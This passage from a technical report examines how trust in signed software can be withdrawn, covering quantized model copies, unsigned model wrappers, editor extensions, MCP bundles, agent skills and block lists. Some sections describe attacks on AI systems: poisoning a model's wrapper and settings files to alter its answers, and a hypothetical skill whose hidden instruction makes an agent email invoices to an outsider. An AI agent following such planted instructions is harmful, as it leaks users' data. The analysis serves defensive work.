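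CoSAI says that if a signed claim is false, users can place less trust in whoever signed it. That may be reasonable for a dishonest publisher, but it is a poor response to an honest one that reports its own mistake, because it discourages publishers from reporting mistakes.

### Why quantized copies escape

Blocking the key and blocking the hash both fail if the user runs a different file. Many people don't have enough memory to run a model as its developer released it. A model with seven billion weights needs about 14 GB when each weight takes 16 bits. Quantization stores the weights less precisely, and at four bits each they fit into about 3.5 GB, plus some overhead. Enthusiasts and companies make these smaller versions, often in the GGUF format, and upload them for others to run with free programs such as llama.cpp.

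A quantized file has different hashes from the original, and its maker is usually not the original publisher. If the publisher revokes its certificate or announces the hash of a bad model, a verifier checking the quantized copy will find no match. The maker can sign the quantized file, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that the signature proves only who made the file. A dishonest maker could also sign a sabotaged version.

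Verifiers could establish the connection by repeating the conversion. If a registry quantized the withdrawn model in the same way and got exactly the same bytes, it would know that the copy came from that model. Liu and Tsai describe the quantized file as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E),

where T is the conversion and W the original weights. The recipe θ sets the precision for each part of the model, and C is calibration data about which weights matter most. M covers the tokenizer, the chat template and other descriptive data, and E is the computing environment, including the version of the quantizing program and how somebody compiled it. Anyone repeating the conversion has to get all of these right.

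The researchers examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that contained no weights in that format. By a generous count, the original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of the remaining 198. But none of the 198 fully recorded the computing environment, so none met the researchers' standard for an independent check. The test itself partly explains this result, because GGUF has no field for that information. Only 19 of the repositories' description pages named the version of llama.cpp the maker used.

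The environment matters because computers round numbers differently. For example, a processor that keeps three significant digits and rounds after multiplying computes 1.23 × 1.01 − 1.24 as 1.24 − 1.24, which is 0. One that does both operations in a single step rounds only at the end and gets 0.0023. During quantization, such tiny differences can change the scale chosen for a block of weights, which changes the bytes in the file. Liu and Tsai quantized the same model with standard settings on an Apple computer and on a Linux machine with another type of processor. The resulting files differed in three of the four formats they tried.

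Turning off the single-step calculation when compiling the program made all four match. In a test of how well the model predicted text, the error measure rose from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight published files from four repositories. They reproduced one using only the information on the description pages. They reproduced seven on one type of processor after reading the exact recipe from the published files and using the right compiler setting. The last file was made with an older version of llama.cpp that tailored its calculations to the maker's processor, and none of the six configurations they tried reproduced it.

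The calibration data was harder to recreate. The researchers recalculated it for one model from the same text the maker had used. None of the 186 entries matched exactly, and quantizing with the new data changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of numbers. Makers therefore need to publish the calibration file itself.

These results are encouraging for recent files, although the trial covered only a handful of repositories, all from one maker. The 198 repositories belonged to 61 publishers, so a few prolific publishers could make many popular files checkable by recording a little more information.

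Liu and Tsai warn that repeating the conversion offers no protection if the original model is malicious, because an honest conversion of a bad model will match perfectly. But a perfect match is useful for withdrawing a model, because it proves that the quantized copy came from the one the publisher has disowned. Many repositories name the model they are based on, so a registry could start with the easier step of warning the makers and users of those copies. This would miss copies whose makers left the name out.

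Fine-tuned models are harder to trace because fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new data, changes the weights in ways that an outsider usually cannot reproduce. It may also remove the flaw, so blocking every descendant could be excessive. CoSAI advises anyone who fine-tunes, quantizes or otherwise alters a model to sign the result. It also describes a later stage in which these signatures form a chain back to the original, which a verifier could search for a withdrawn ancestor. The OMS tool does not yet record this history, but its developers plan to add it.

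### Unsigned templates and settings

An attacker may not need to alter a model's weights to change its output. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) changed the output of 15 language and image-reading models by modifying only the files around them. They altered the wrapper script that prepares prompts and processes answers, as well as the settings file it reads. When a hidden marker in the wrapper matched codes in the settings file, the wrapper changed the model's answer before the user saw it, for example by adding text.

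This attack works only if somebody supplies a secret key on the computer where the model runs, which an outsider may be unable to do. Simpler versions kept the trigger in only one of the two files, where an inspection could easily find it. But the attack did not change the weights, so a signature covering only the weights would have remained valid.

OMS can cover these files because its manifest lists nearly everything in the folder by default. However, a publisher can exclude files, and from version 1.1.0 the signature can record which ones so that the verifier skips them automatically. This is convenient for notes and temporary files, but if a publisher excludes a chat template because it changes often, anyone who runs a mirror can rewrite the template without invalidating the signature.

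Version 1.1.0 also lets the user ignore files in the folder that are not in the manifest. An attacker could then add a file that the loader reads, and verification would still succeed. The certificate example in sampras343's instructions includes this option, so people who copy the command will skip the check for added files, perhaps without realising it. Wrappers often come from a separate source, such as a code repository or an example notebook, in which case the model's signature does not cover them.

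A quantized model file in the GGUF format contains the chat template as well as the weights. When Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce published files, they compared only the weights, because the quantizing program writes local file names into the metadata. A verifier that used this method would need a separate check to detect a rewritten template.

Revocation cannot help with any of these changes. The attacker has not stolen a key or signed anything, and the publisher has no reason to withdraw its signature from files that are still genuine.

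### Could registries manage without signatures?

Given these gaps, a registry might reasonably rely on its own controls. It can delete a bad model within minutes and suspend the account that uploaded it. These controls work for unsigned models, do not depend on users running a verification command, and stop all new downloads from that registry. Even Sigstore's launch announcement allows for users who would rather trust the registry than check signatures.

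Deleting a withdrawn model from the registry is the better protection for people who try to download it later, because its signature would probably still pass under every OMS method. Deletion does nothing for people who already have the model, and it assumes that the registry is honest and secure. Signing protects against a registry altering a model, but only for users who check the signature and know whose to expect, so CoSAI's claim that signing completely removes this danger is too strong. For those users, signing would also have exposed a model altered in transit with one of eMudhra's weak keys, which the registry could not have prevented.

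Signatures also help find copies that remain after a model file is deleted. A hospital group with hundreds of models in its cache may not know which contain a withdrawn file, especially if employees have renamed the folders. If it verified the models on arrival and kept their signature files, it can search the manifests in those files for the withdrawn file's hash in seconds. Without the signature files, it would have to hash every model again, and a single weight file is often tens of gigabytes.

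## Can trust in a signed plugin, extension or agent tool be withdrawn?

A model's weights do nothing until another program loads them, but plugins, extensions and agent tools can act on the user's computer. Some contain ordinary code. Others contain instructions for an AI agent, a system in which a model carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or using other tools.

Editor extensions add features to code editors such as Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code). The npm and PyPI registries distribute packages that developers build into JavaScript and Python programs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that provides those tools and data. *Adopting the MCP Bundle format (.mcpb) for portable local servers* (Soria Parra and Xie, 2025) describes an MCP bundle as a ZIP archive that contains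 a server and a file describing it, and that a user can install with one click.

An agent skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent follows for a particular kind of task. According to Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, installing a Claude Code plugin adds any skills, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically) it contains.

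### Why these packages are riskier than a model's weights

Microsoft's *Extension runtime security* explains that an extension has the same permissions as VS Code. It can read and change the user's files, send data over the network and start other programs. According to Anthropic, the server in an MCP bundle also runs on the user's machine, where it can reach local files and systems behind a company's firewall.

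Red Hat (2026) warned that nothing in a Claude Code plugin runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can do. The user consents once, when installing the plugin. After that, a skill can call a command, the command can run a script, and the script can contact an MCP server, all without separate approval.

A skill can do damage without containing any code. Suppose a skill for filing invoices includes an instruction to email a copy of each one to an outside address. An agent with access to the user's email might follow it, and a scanner that looks only for malicious code would not detect the instruction.

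The rules of Anthropic's software directory forbid hidden or encoded instructions, as well as skills that direct Claude to fetch its instructions from outside sources. Without the second rule, a publisher could sign a skill that tells the agent to follow the instructions on a certain web page. Whoever controls the page could later change the agent's behaviour without invalidating the skill's signature.

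### Removing, revoking and disabling

Suppose a thief steals a publisher's signing key on 1 March and releases a malicious version of its editor extension. The registry learns of this on 5 March. The table shows what each of three possible responses would achieve on its own.

| Response | New download from the registry | Installation from a saved file | Copy already installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The registry removes the listing | Blocked | Still possible | Keeps running |
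| A CA revokes the publisher's certificate | Blocked if the editor checks for revocation | Blocked if the editor checks for revocation | Keeps running unless the editor checks again at each start |
| The editor disables installed copies | Still possible | Still possible | Stops running |

A registry that announces it has "removed" a malicious package may have only stopped new downloads, without disabling the copies already installed. Even disabling every copy does not undo the harm, because the package may already have copied the user's passwords or installed another program.

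The next table compares six systems. "Unknown" means that the sources discussed below do not establish whether a system has the protection.

| System | Who signs | When the verifier checks | List of withdrawn items | Can anyone disable installed copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code extensions | Microsoft's Marketplace | At installation; unknown at start | Block list | Yes, VS Code uninstalls them |
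| npm packages | The registry, and sometimes the build workflow | When the developer runs a command | Unknown | Unknown |
| MCP bundles in Claude Desktop | The publisher, optionally | At installation, if an administrator requires signatures | Unknown | Yes, an organisation's administrator |
| Official MCP Registry | Unknown | Unknown | "Deleted" status | Unknown |
| Plugins in an organisation's Claude catalogue | Unknown; the catalogue can list hashes | Before unpacking, if there is a hash | Unknown | Partly, through settings |
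| Robot capability packages | The publisher | At installation | None | No method described |

### Visual Studio Code extensions

Microsoft's Visual Studio Marketplace signs every extension when the publisher releases it, and VS Code checks the signature at installation. A valid signature therefore shows that the file came from the Marketplace and that nobody has altered it since. An attacker who takes over a publisher's account can upload malware and have it signed too if it passes Microsoft's checks, which include scans by several antivirus engines and a test run on an isolated virtual machine.

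Revoking the Marketplace's signing key would affect every extension, so Microsoft uses a block list instead. When Microsoft confirms that an extension is malicious, or finds a vulnerability in one of the extension's dependencies, it removes the extension from the Marketplace and adds it to the block list. VS Code then automatically uninstalls any existing copies.

By June 2025, Microsoft (2025) had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code that year and removed 110 of them. It said that blocking such extensions also prevents future installations, and that it bans the publisher if necessary. This is the clearest documented case of a registry affecting copies already installed, but the figures do not show how many people had used the extensions or for how long.

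VS Code also has to fetch the block list, but Microsoft's description does not specify how often it does so or what happens when a computer is offline. It is also unclear whether banning a publisher disables that publisher's other extensions.

### Nx Console and the two-hour delay

Attackers released a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for the build tool Nx, as version 18.95.0. *Defending Your IDE*, a blog post that cites the project's own account of the attack, reports that this version was available for 11 minutes on the Marketplace and 33 minutes on Open VSX, a separate registry. It is unclear whether VS Code uninstalled the malicious version from computers that already had it.

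Automatic updates can spread a bad version widely even in so short a time. As an illustration, suppose a million editors each look for updates once every 12 hours, at evenly spread times. If a malicious version is online for t minutes, the number that download it is about

1,000,000 × t / 720.

That gives about 15,000 editors in 11 minutes and 46,000 in 33. If every editor waited an hour before installing a new version, none would have installed this one, so the blog post recommends a waiting period.

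VS Code had no such feature when the post appeared, but Microsoft has since added a two-hour delay to automatic updates, according to TJS Security Command Center's *VS Code Implements 2-Hour Extension Auto-Update Delay to Counter Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This briefing was generated automatically, so it is weaker evidence than Microsoft's own documentation. It also says some publishers are exempt, so an attacker who took over an exempt publisher's account would presumably avoid the delay.

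The delay helps only if someone discovers the malware within two hours. In April 2026, researchers linked 73 extensions on Open VSX to GlassWorm, an information-stealing campaign. The Hacker News (2026) reported that all 73 were copies of legitimate extensions and had appeared at the start of the month. Researchers had confirmed that six were malicious. The others seemed to be "sleepers", harmless extensions meant to win users' trust before a later update made them dangerous.

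Two months earlier, the Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, had announced plans to check extensions before they are published. Until then it had relied mainly on investigating reports after publication, according to The Hacker News' *Visual Studio Code*. A check of a sleeper's first version would probably find nothing wrong, so the registry would also have to check every update.

According to the security company Socket, Open VSX supplies extensions to Cursor, Windsurf, VSCodium and other editors based on VS Code. Microsoft's forced removal policy covers its own Marketplace and VS Code. It is unknown whether the other editors uninstall an extension after Open VSX removes it, or what happened to installed copies of the six GlassWorm extensions.

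Socket sells a filter that sits between the editor and both registries and blocks downloads of extensions it has flagged. A company can use it to block an extension for its own staff before the registry removes it, but the filter does not disable copies they already have.

### npm packages

The npm registry signs the packages it distributes. GitHub's *A new npm audit signatures command to verify npm package integrity* (2022) introduced `npm audit signatures`, which checks these signatures and reports an error if any are missing or invalid. A developer has to run the command or include it in an automated build, and the announcement does not mention an automatic check during installation. Neither the registry's signature nor npm's Sigstore record of the build workflow would have exposed the TanStack malware.

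The announcement describes no list of revoked packages and no way to disable a package on a developer's computer, so npm's current behaviour on both points is unknown. Even if npm could delete installed packages, it would not reach the copies that developers have built into finished apps and websites, which keep working without any connection to the registry. To remove a malicious package from an app, the app's publisher has to release a new version, and users then have to install it.

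### MCP bundles in Claude Desktop

A publisher can sign an MCP bundle with a certificate from a CA or with a self-signed one. Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, has a setting that makes it refuse to install unsigned bundles. Anthropic's *MCP, plugins, skills, and hooks* covers deployments where an organisation supplies the Claude models through its own provider, and in these the setting is off until an administrator turns it on. Even then, the app does not check the signature of a bundle inside a plugin, so a plugin can bring in an unsigned one.

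Anthropic does not mention revocation in its description of the setting, so it is unknown whether Claude Desktop would reject a bundle if a CA had revoked the publisher's certificate.

The tool for making bundles had a more basic fault: its verification command reported every signed bundle as unsigned. In March 2026, bryan-anthropic proposed a correction, *fix*, which traced the fault to an unfinished library function. The function always produced an error, which the tool interpreted as a missing signature. The project's test missed the fault because it accepted "unsigned" as a correct result for a signed bundle.

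The developer closed this proposal in favour of an earlier one, and another programmer submitted a further correction on 2 June 2026. It is unclear whether the project has since fixed the command, or whether Claude Desktop relies on the same code. People who always see "unsigned" cannot use the command to tell a genuine bundle from a forged one, and they have no reason to take the message seriously. However, the fault did not make an altered bundle look genuine.

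Administrators have stronger controls over installed copies. One setting stops all installed bundles from loading, except those inside plugins. Organisations on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can also turn on an allow list, which limits users to installing the extensions on it. Anthropic's *Enabling and using the desktop extension allowlist* warns that turning on the list deletes every desktop extension already installed, so it suggests doing this outside working hours.

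The article also explains how to remove a single extension from the allow list, but not whether this deletes existing copies. An administrator could test this with a harmless extension. The allow list does not detect changes made to an extension's files after installation.

Organisations hold these controls. Anthropic reserves the right to remove a server from its public directory, but it is unknown whether Anthropic can also disable a copy on a private user's computer.

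### The official MCP Registry

The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry holds descriptions of servers. To publish under a name, a developer has to prove control of it through a GitHub account, an internet domain or a website. According to the MCP documentation, the registry leaves scanning the servers' code to others.

Under the Model Context Protocol registry's moderation policy, maintainers remove spam and malicious servers but keep those that merely have security vulnerabilities. When they remove a server, they set its status to "deleted" but normally leave its description readable. VS Code's block list is stricter, since Microsoft also uses it for extensions with vulnerable dependencies.

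Many users may find servers through aggregators, which are other catalogues that copy the registry's data. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends that aggregators keep each server's status up to date, and they can request all changes since a given date from the registry. Leaving a deleted server's description readable lets aggregators see that its status has changed.

However, this is only a recommendation. The guidance has no equivalent of a revocation list's next-update date, so a neglected catalogue could keep offering a malicious server indefinitely. It is unknown whether an app that learns of the deletion also stops a server already installed.

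Some MCP servers run on their operator's computers, and the user's app connects to them over the internet. The operator can change what such a server does at any time without the user installing anything, so a signature on a package offers no protection against those changes. An organisation that manages the connection itself can withdraw access quickly. Claude Desktop, for example, lets administrators block individual tools on the servers they supply.

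An Internet-Draft by Sharif would add revocation checks to MCP. The draft is a proposal to the body that develops internet standards, but it is not a standard. It covers how a client finds the revocation service and what the client does when a check fails. The choice between soft fail and hard fail would then arise in MCP, as it does in Windows and macOS.

### Skills and plugins for agents

ClawHub is a marketplace of skills and plugins for the AI agent OpenClaw. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, users can report unsafe packages, and moderators can put releases on hold, hide listings or act against accounts. These measures affect what people can find and install. It is unknown who signs the skills or whether OpenClaw can disable one that a user has already installed.

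Claude Code plugins come from catalogues that anyone can create. Red Hat objected that updates to these plugins have no fixed version number or hash. Anyone who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever the project's main code branch contains at that moment, so one malicious change reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards.

Organisations can set up a safer plugin catalogue in Claude Desktop. An administrator can tie the catalogue to one revision, and a catalogue hosted on a web server can list each plugin's SHA-256 hash, which Claude Desktop checks before unpacking the plugin. If any plugin in the download fails the check, the app installs none of them.

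A hash identifies a file but not its publisher, and anyone who can edit the catalogue can replace a plugin and its hash together. There is also no signer to revoke, so the organisation withdraws a plugin by changing the catalogue. Claude Desktop's regular synchronisation should then carry the change to the organisation's computers.

Other settings vary in their effect on installed copies. If an administrator forbids outside catalogues, plugins from them stay on the disk but no longer load in the app. If the administrator forbids user uploads, plugins uploaded earlier stay in place, and skills already on the computer keep working after new ones are forbidden. Someone responding to a malicious skill could easily choose a setting that blocks new skills but leaves the malicious one working.

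Anthropic also offers a scan for skills, which is off by default. Once an administrator turns it on, a Claude model checks each skill that a user creates, uploads or edits, and the app blocks any that fail. Skills saved before then remain available, and the app does not scan them until the user saves them again.

The scan can invalidate a file's signature. The app removes or replaces characters that are invisible to the model but still affect a program that runs the file, and it also changes Windows line endings. It saves the changed text, so a signed PowerShell script no longer matches its signature. An organisation that needs the signature has to distribute the script inside a plugin, which the app neither scans nor changes.

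### A robot marketplace without a revocation list

In *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) describe a signing system they built for packages that give robots new abilities, and they are unusually open about its limits. The system does without certificate authorities because a hospital and a warehouse may use the same robot but trust different publishers, many sites have no internet connection, and one or two engineers may look after dozens of robots.

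Each site runs a program called a bridge, which installs packages and keeps a folder of trusted public keys. Let m be a package, σ its signature, pk the publisher's public key and T the set of keys in the folder. In strict mode, the bridge installs the package only if

Verify(pk, SHA-256(m), σ) succeeds and pk ∈ T.

An engineer withdraws trust from a publisher by deleting its key from the folder, which takes seconds and needs no network connection. An operator with one bridge could do this on the day it learned of a theft, without waiting for a CA.

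But there is no revocation list, so the engineer has to repeat the deletion on every bridge. Qin and colleagues consider this adequate for a household robot but not for a warehouse with 1,000 robots. If each robot had its own bridge and each deletion took five minutes, one engineer would need 5,000 minutes, or more than two working weeks. Meanwhile the thief could keep signing packages that the remaining robots would accept. The researchers suggest adding a revocation list and a tool to distribute it.

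Deleting the key has little effect outside strict mode. By default, the bridge warns about a package from an untrusted publisher but still installs it. It always rejects a package altered since signing.

In 1,000 trials, the strict-mode bridge refused every package signed with a key the operator had removed, which confirms that the program follows its rule. The trials did not measure how long a withdrawal takes across many machines, because each one began after the removal.

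A separate feature lets the operator set a minimum version for a package, which helps when an old release is dangerous but its publisher is still trustworthy. With this feature on, the bridge blocked 966 of 1,000 attempts to install older versions. The other 34 got through because the program misread unusual spaces or suffixes in their version numbers. The feature is off by default, and without it the bridge blocked none of the attempts.

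All these checks happen at installation. A malicious package already on a robot keeps working after the engineer deletes the publisher's key, and the paper describes no way to disable it, which is a serious gap for machines that can injure people. The registry doesn't help either, since its only listed operations are uploading, downloading and listing packages.

Qin and colleagues also built a version that requires several signatures, for example from two of three parties such as the manufacturer, the customer and a regulator. A thief with one key could not get a package installed, so quick revocation would matter less. The researchers tested this version with 10,000 simulated attacks, but none used a key stolen from one of the three parties, so they have argued for its main benefit but not tested it. This version works only if each party examines the package before signing it, which takes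 far more effort than managing the keys.

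## What makes a withdrawal of trust reach the verifier?

A live query to a CA fails if the verifier cannot reach the CA's server, and an attacker on the same network can block the connection. Other designs deliver revocation information to the verifier before anyone opens the file. A vendor can regularly send out a block list, or a developer can build one into a program. A registry can also sign data that soon expires, so the verifier must fetch a new copy before it accepts anything else.

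### Block lists in browsers

In 2012 Google planned to end Chrome's live queries to CAs. *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on a Chrome developer's blog, ImperialViolet, explained that a successful query took nearly a second on average and revealed to the CA which site the user was visiting. Because of soft fail, the queries also gave no protection from an attacker who could block them. Chrome would instead receive a list of revoked certificates through its update system and apply it without restarting.

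An attacker can defeat a live query by interfering with the network for a few seconds during the attack, but to defeat a list sent in advance, they have to block every update between the revocation and the attack. If a CA revokes a certificate on Monday and the victim joins the attacker's Wi-Fi on Friday, Chrome has had four days to fetch the updated list over other networks.

Google keeps these lists, called CRLSets, small. According to Chromium's *CRLSets*, they are mainly meant to block certificates quickly in an emergency, though they also include some ordinary revocations. Mozilla's *CRLite* reports that they contained about 35,000 of the four million revocations then in force, or roughly 1%. Chrome does not normally query CAs as well, so it would accept most of the other revoked certificates.

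Mozilla used to have to release a new version of Firefox whenever it wanted to block a certificate, a problem described in Mozilla's *Security/Features/Browser CRL*. In 2015 it introduced OneCRL, a list that Firefox downloads separately. OneCRL covers every intermediate CA that a CA has revoked, plus exceptional cases that Mozilla adds by hand, according to Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox*. Routine updates usually come once a month. Before releasing one batch of entries in December 2024, Mozilla's staff confirmed that they were correct and planned to test them in a development copy of Firefox, according to Mozilla's *CCADB entries generated 2024-12-21T17:00:38Z*. Mozilla can move much faster in an emergency, as it did with eMudhra's weak keys.

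For ordinary website certificates, Firefox now has CRLite, a compressed record of all the revoked certificates in the public transparency logs. Firefox updates it every 12 hours, downloading about 300 kB a day, whereas the CAs' own lists total 300 MB. A new copy of Firefox lacks this protection until its first download finishes. In Mozilla's *Bug 1429800*, a tester found that Firefox rejected a revoked test certificate only after the data arrived, and a developer explained that this might take more than five minutes.

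None of these lists covers code signing. But CRLite shows that a vendor can send every revocation to every user, which Google thought in 2012 would take too much data.

### The Windows list of disallowed certificates

Windows has a similar list, called the Disallowed list, for certificates of all kinds, including those for code signing. Microsoft told the CA/Browser Forum that it designed the list for major security incidents and that an entry can name either an intermediate CA or a single publisher's certificate. When Microsoft no longer trusts a root CA, it can also take the milder step of disabling the root from a certain date while leaving code-signing certificates issued before then valid. This keeps existing software trusted, along with any malware signed with those certificates.

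Windows checks for a new list every day by default, according to Microsoft's *Certificate trust*. For networks without an internet connection, Microsoft's *Configure trusted roots and disallowed certificates in Windows* describes a workaround in which one connected computer downloads the files, about 1.5 MB in all, to a shared folder from which the others update. If no computer on the network is connected, someone has to bring the files in on a removable drive. The easiest way for an administrator to find out that updates have stopped is to check when Windows last synchronised.

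### The driver list that went almost three years without an update

Attackers can get into the Windows kernel without a stolen key by installing a genuine driver that has a security flaw and exploiting the flaw. The publisher has done nothing dishonest, and revoking its certificate would also affect its safe drivers. Microsoft therefore keeps a separate list of vulnerable drivers. Users can turn this list off, unlike Driver.STL, which Microsoft used against malicious drivers in 2023.

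In December 2021, Microsoft (2021) stated that Windows Update automatically delivered this list to several kinds of computer, including those with memory integrity, a feature that protects the kernel's code checks. The security researcher Will Dormann found in 2022 that it did not. The Stack's *Windows fails to update vulnerable driver blocklist for THREE YEARS* reported that a fully updated copy of Windows 10 version 21H2 had a list dated 12 December 2019. Windows kept using the list that came with the installed version and never fetched a newer one.

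Microsoft first changed its documentation to match what Windows did and offered a manual download. Dormann warned that installing it incorrectly could block every driver on the computer. Microsoft later blamed a "gap in synchronization across OS versions", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's own mistake may have left users at risk of malware attacks*. Microsoft's *KB5020779—The vulnerable driver blocklist after the October 2022 preview release* announced the correction, which gave older versions of Windows the same list as Windows 11.

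The fault lasted so long partly because Windows kept blocking the drivers on its old list and gave no warning about drivers missing from it. If the list had carried an expiry date that Windows checked, every affected computer could have detected the fault.

Updates are still slow. Microsoft normally revises the list with each major release of Windows, once or twice a year, although users can now get the newest version as an optional update. Microsoft also publishes a fuller list but leaves administrators to install it themselves, because blocking a driver can stop hardware from working or crash the computer. CISA's *Microsoft Windows inconsistent driver blocking* (2025) classed the difference between the two lists as a low-severity vulnerability. It also describes a second fault, in which Windows may ignore entries that combine a certificate with a file name or version number.

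An update of 14 April 2026 shows why Microsoft hesitates to block vulnerable drivers. It blocked psmounterex.sys, a driver used by some backup programs, because of a flaw that researchers had catalogued in 2023. Microsoft's *April 2026 Windows security updates introduce protections to known vulnerable kernel drivers* warned that these programs might still create backups but fail to open them. Some people may have learned this only when they needed to restore lost files.

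### The power of the list's owner

The owner of a block list can overrule CAs and publishers. Mozilla can block a certificate that the CA has not revoked, and Microsoft can disable a driver that its publisher considers safe. Feisty Duck's *Mozilla fixes certificate revocation checking* points out that the major browser makers each built their own replacement for revocation checking. A certificate can therefore be blocked in one browser and accepted in another. Outsiders can follow some of Mozilla's decisions on its public bug tracker. Google publishes the code that applies CRLSets, but not how it chooses the entries.

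Under the 2026 Windows driver policy, anyone who needs even one older driver that Microsoft has not allowed must turn off the whole policy. Microsoft says that since the July 2026 update, an administrator can do this with one command and a restart. Malware with administrator rights could presumably do the same. Microsoft has also raised the hours of use required before blocking begins from 100 to 250, according to its current instructions.

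Vendors can reasonably answer this objection. Microsoft can already change any part of Windows through an update, so a block list adds little to its power, and no CA can reach as many computers within hours. The objection is stronger against lists that give the people affected no reasons, no appeal and no local exception. A company that could allow one blocked driver at its own risk would have less reason to turn off the protection entirely.

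### Lists built into software

A deny list compiled into a program needs no network connection, so an attacker cannot block its delivery. Go's list of eMudhra's keys works this way. Go's maintainers decide what to block, but a new block never reaches a program that its developer has stopped rebuilding.

Some software combines a built-in list with updates. Chrome's source code contains a *Certificate Blocklist* of past incidents, including CAs that Google no longer trusts, and Chrome also receives updates called CRLSets. *System hash blacklist* (Howells, 2016) is the part of the Linux kernel that holds a list of blocked hashes. An optional setting now lets an administrator add signed entries while the system is running.

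Small devices may have no room for a growing revocation list. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* suggests that the manufacturer store several public keys in protected memory, with a table of which ones are revoked. If a thief steals one private key, the device can reject that key and accept new software signed with another. But the manufacturer has to choose the number of keys in advance, so a device built with four can replace a stolen key only three times. Somebody also has to deliver the instruction to revoke each key to the device.

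### Signed data that expires

A block list leaves a file trusted until an entry for it arrives. Under The Update Framework, which Sigstore uses to distribute its own keys, the verifier instead accepts a file only with a recent signed statement that the file is still on offer.

The registry signs four kinds of metadata. The root file lists the trusted keys. The targets file lists the hashes of the available packages. The snapshot file records which version of the targets file is current, and the timestamp file identifies the current snapshot. Each file has an expiry date. The timestamp file usually expires first, perhaps a day after it is signed. To install a package, the verifier takes these steps.

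1. It looks for a newer root file and checks that enough of the old and new key holders have signed it.
2. It fetches the timestamp file, checks the signature and version number, and stops if the file has expired.
3. It fetches the snapshot and targets files that the timestamp file leads to and checks them in the same way.
4. It downloads the package and compares its hash with the one in the targets file.

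To withdraw a package, the registry removes it from the targets file and signs new metadata. An attacker who controls the network can replay the old files, which still list the package, but only until the timestamp file expires. After that, the verifier will not install anything without fresh metadata, so the withdrawal does not depend on a warning that the attacker could block.

Unlike a block list, this design stops installation when it fails. If the registry's automatic signing breaks down, no user can install software once the timestamp file expires. The key that signs the timestamp file also has to stay online, where a thief could steal it and keep declaring an old snapshot current until that snapshot expires. The verifier checks a package when fetching it, so a copy already on the disk keeps running unless the program that loads it repeats the check.

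| Design | Who decides | Usual time between updates | Without a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneCRL | Mozilla, mostly following CAs | A month, or hours in an emergency | Firefox keeps its last list |
| CRLSets | Google | A day | Chrome keeps its last list |
| Windows disallowed list | Microsoft | A day | Windows keeps its last list |
| Windows vulnerable-driver list | Microsoft | 6 to 12 months, unless the user installs optional updates | Windows keeps its last list |
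| Go's built-in list | Go's maintainers, then each developer | Until the user installs a rebuilt program | Works as of the last build |
| The Update Framework | The registry's key holders | Often a day | New installations stop after expiry |

### How long does the danger last?

The longest time for which a verifier can go on accepting a thief's files is

E = D + C + P + S.

D is the time from the first malicious signature until somebody detects it, and C is the time the CA or vendor takes to decide what to do. P is the time it takes to publish the decision. S is the longest time the verifier may rely on old data. The average will be somewhat lower than E, because most verifiers fetch new data before the last possible moment.

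The following values are illustrative except for the 51 days, which Zhao and colleagues found to be the average time between the signing of Windows malware and its first detection on VirusTotal.

| Verifier | Detect (D) | Decide (C) | Publish (P) | Old data (S) | Total (E) | Largest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer with a daily block list | 51 days | 5 days | 1 day | 1 day | 58 days | Detection, 88% |
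| Build server that stores its list for a day | 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 hour | 24 hours | 28 hours | Old data, 86% |
| Isolated model server, updated by disk every 90 days | 51 days | 5 days | 1 day | 90 days | 147 days | Old data, 61% |

On the desktop computer, updating the list every hour would shorten the total by less than 2%. Faster detection would help far more. The build server downloads popular packages as soon as they appear, and many people watch those packages, so in this example somebody notices the malware within an hour. Hourly updates would cut the server's total from 28 hours to five.

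If an administrator visited the model server every two weeks instead of every quarter, its total would fall from 147 days to 71. Both totals assume that detection takes 51 days, which may be far too optimistic for a model, because antivirus products look for malicious code and a model with altered weights may contain none. If detection took a year, the total would be 461 days with quarterly visits and 385 with fortnightly ones, so the 76 days saved would be a much smaller share of the total.

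The formula applies only if S has a limit. If a verifier accepts an old list indefinitely, an attacker who can block its updates can make S as long as they like. On Windows 10, S for the driver list reached almost three years even though no attacker was blocking updates.

### What should a verifier do with old data?

Many verifiers treat this as a choice between soft fail and hard fail. Debian's *revoke.go*, a copy of a revocation library for Go programs, has a single on-off setting for hard fail, and it is off by default. A grace period lies between the two. Let a signed list be valid for L days, and let the verifier tolerate it for another g days after that. Then

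S = L + g.

Hard fail corresponds to g = 0, and soft fail to a g without limit.

Suppose a CA issues a revocation list for code-signing certificates every seven days, and each list is valid for ten. If the CA's server breaks down just before a new list is due, verifiers have three days left on the old one. A grace period that lets verifiers use an expired list for four more days gives the CA a week to repair the server before anyone loses access to a program. With that much time, users would not have noticed Apple's 2020 outage, which lasted hours. But the grace period also lets an attacker who can block updates keep a verifier on an old list for 14 days instead of ten.

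Firefox has used a small grace period of this kind. According to Mozilla, Firefox treated an OCSP response with no expiry time as valid for 24 hours, then allowed another 24 hours in case the computer's clock was wrong.

During the grace period, the verifier should keep enforcing every block on the old list, because a stolen key is still unsafe when an update is missing. It should also keep trying to fetch a new list and warn whoever can fix the problem, which on an isolated model server is the administrator rather than the doctor reading a summary.

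When the grace period ends, the verifier should refuse new files. Stopping software that is already running is harder to justify. A hospital might reasonably keep using last month's model for a few days when a disk arrives late, even though this would also keep a thief's model running if the server had already accepted one. A server that controls machinery might need to stop running software too.

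Checking whether a revocation list has expired depends on the verifier's clock. If somebody sets an isolated server's clock back by a year, an expired list can look current again. The verifier can guard against this by remembering the latest date it has seen in any signed data and rejecting any clock time earlier than that.

### Should CAs log every code-signing certificate?

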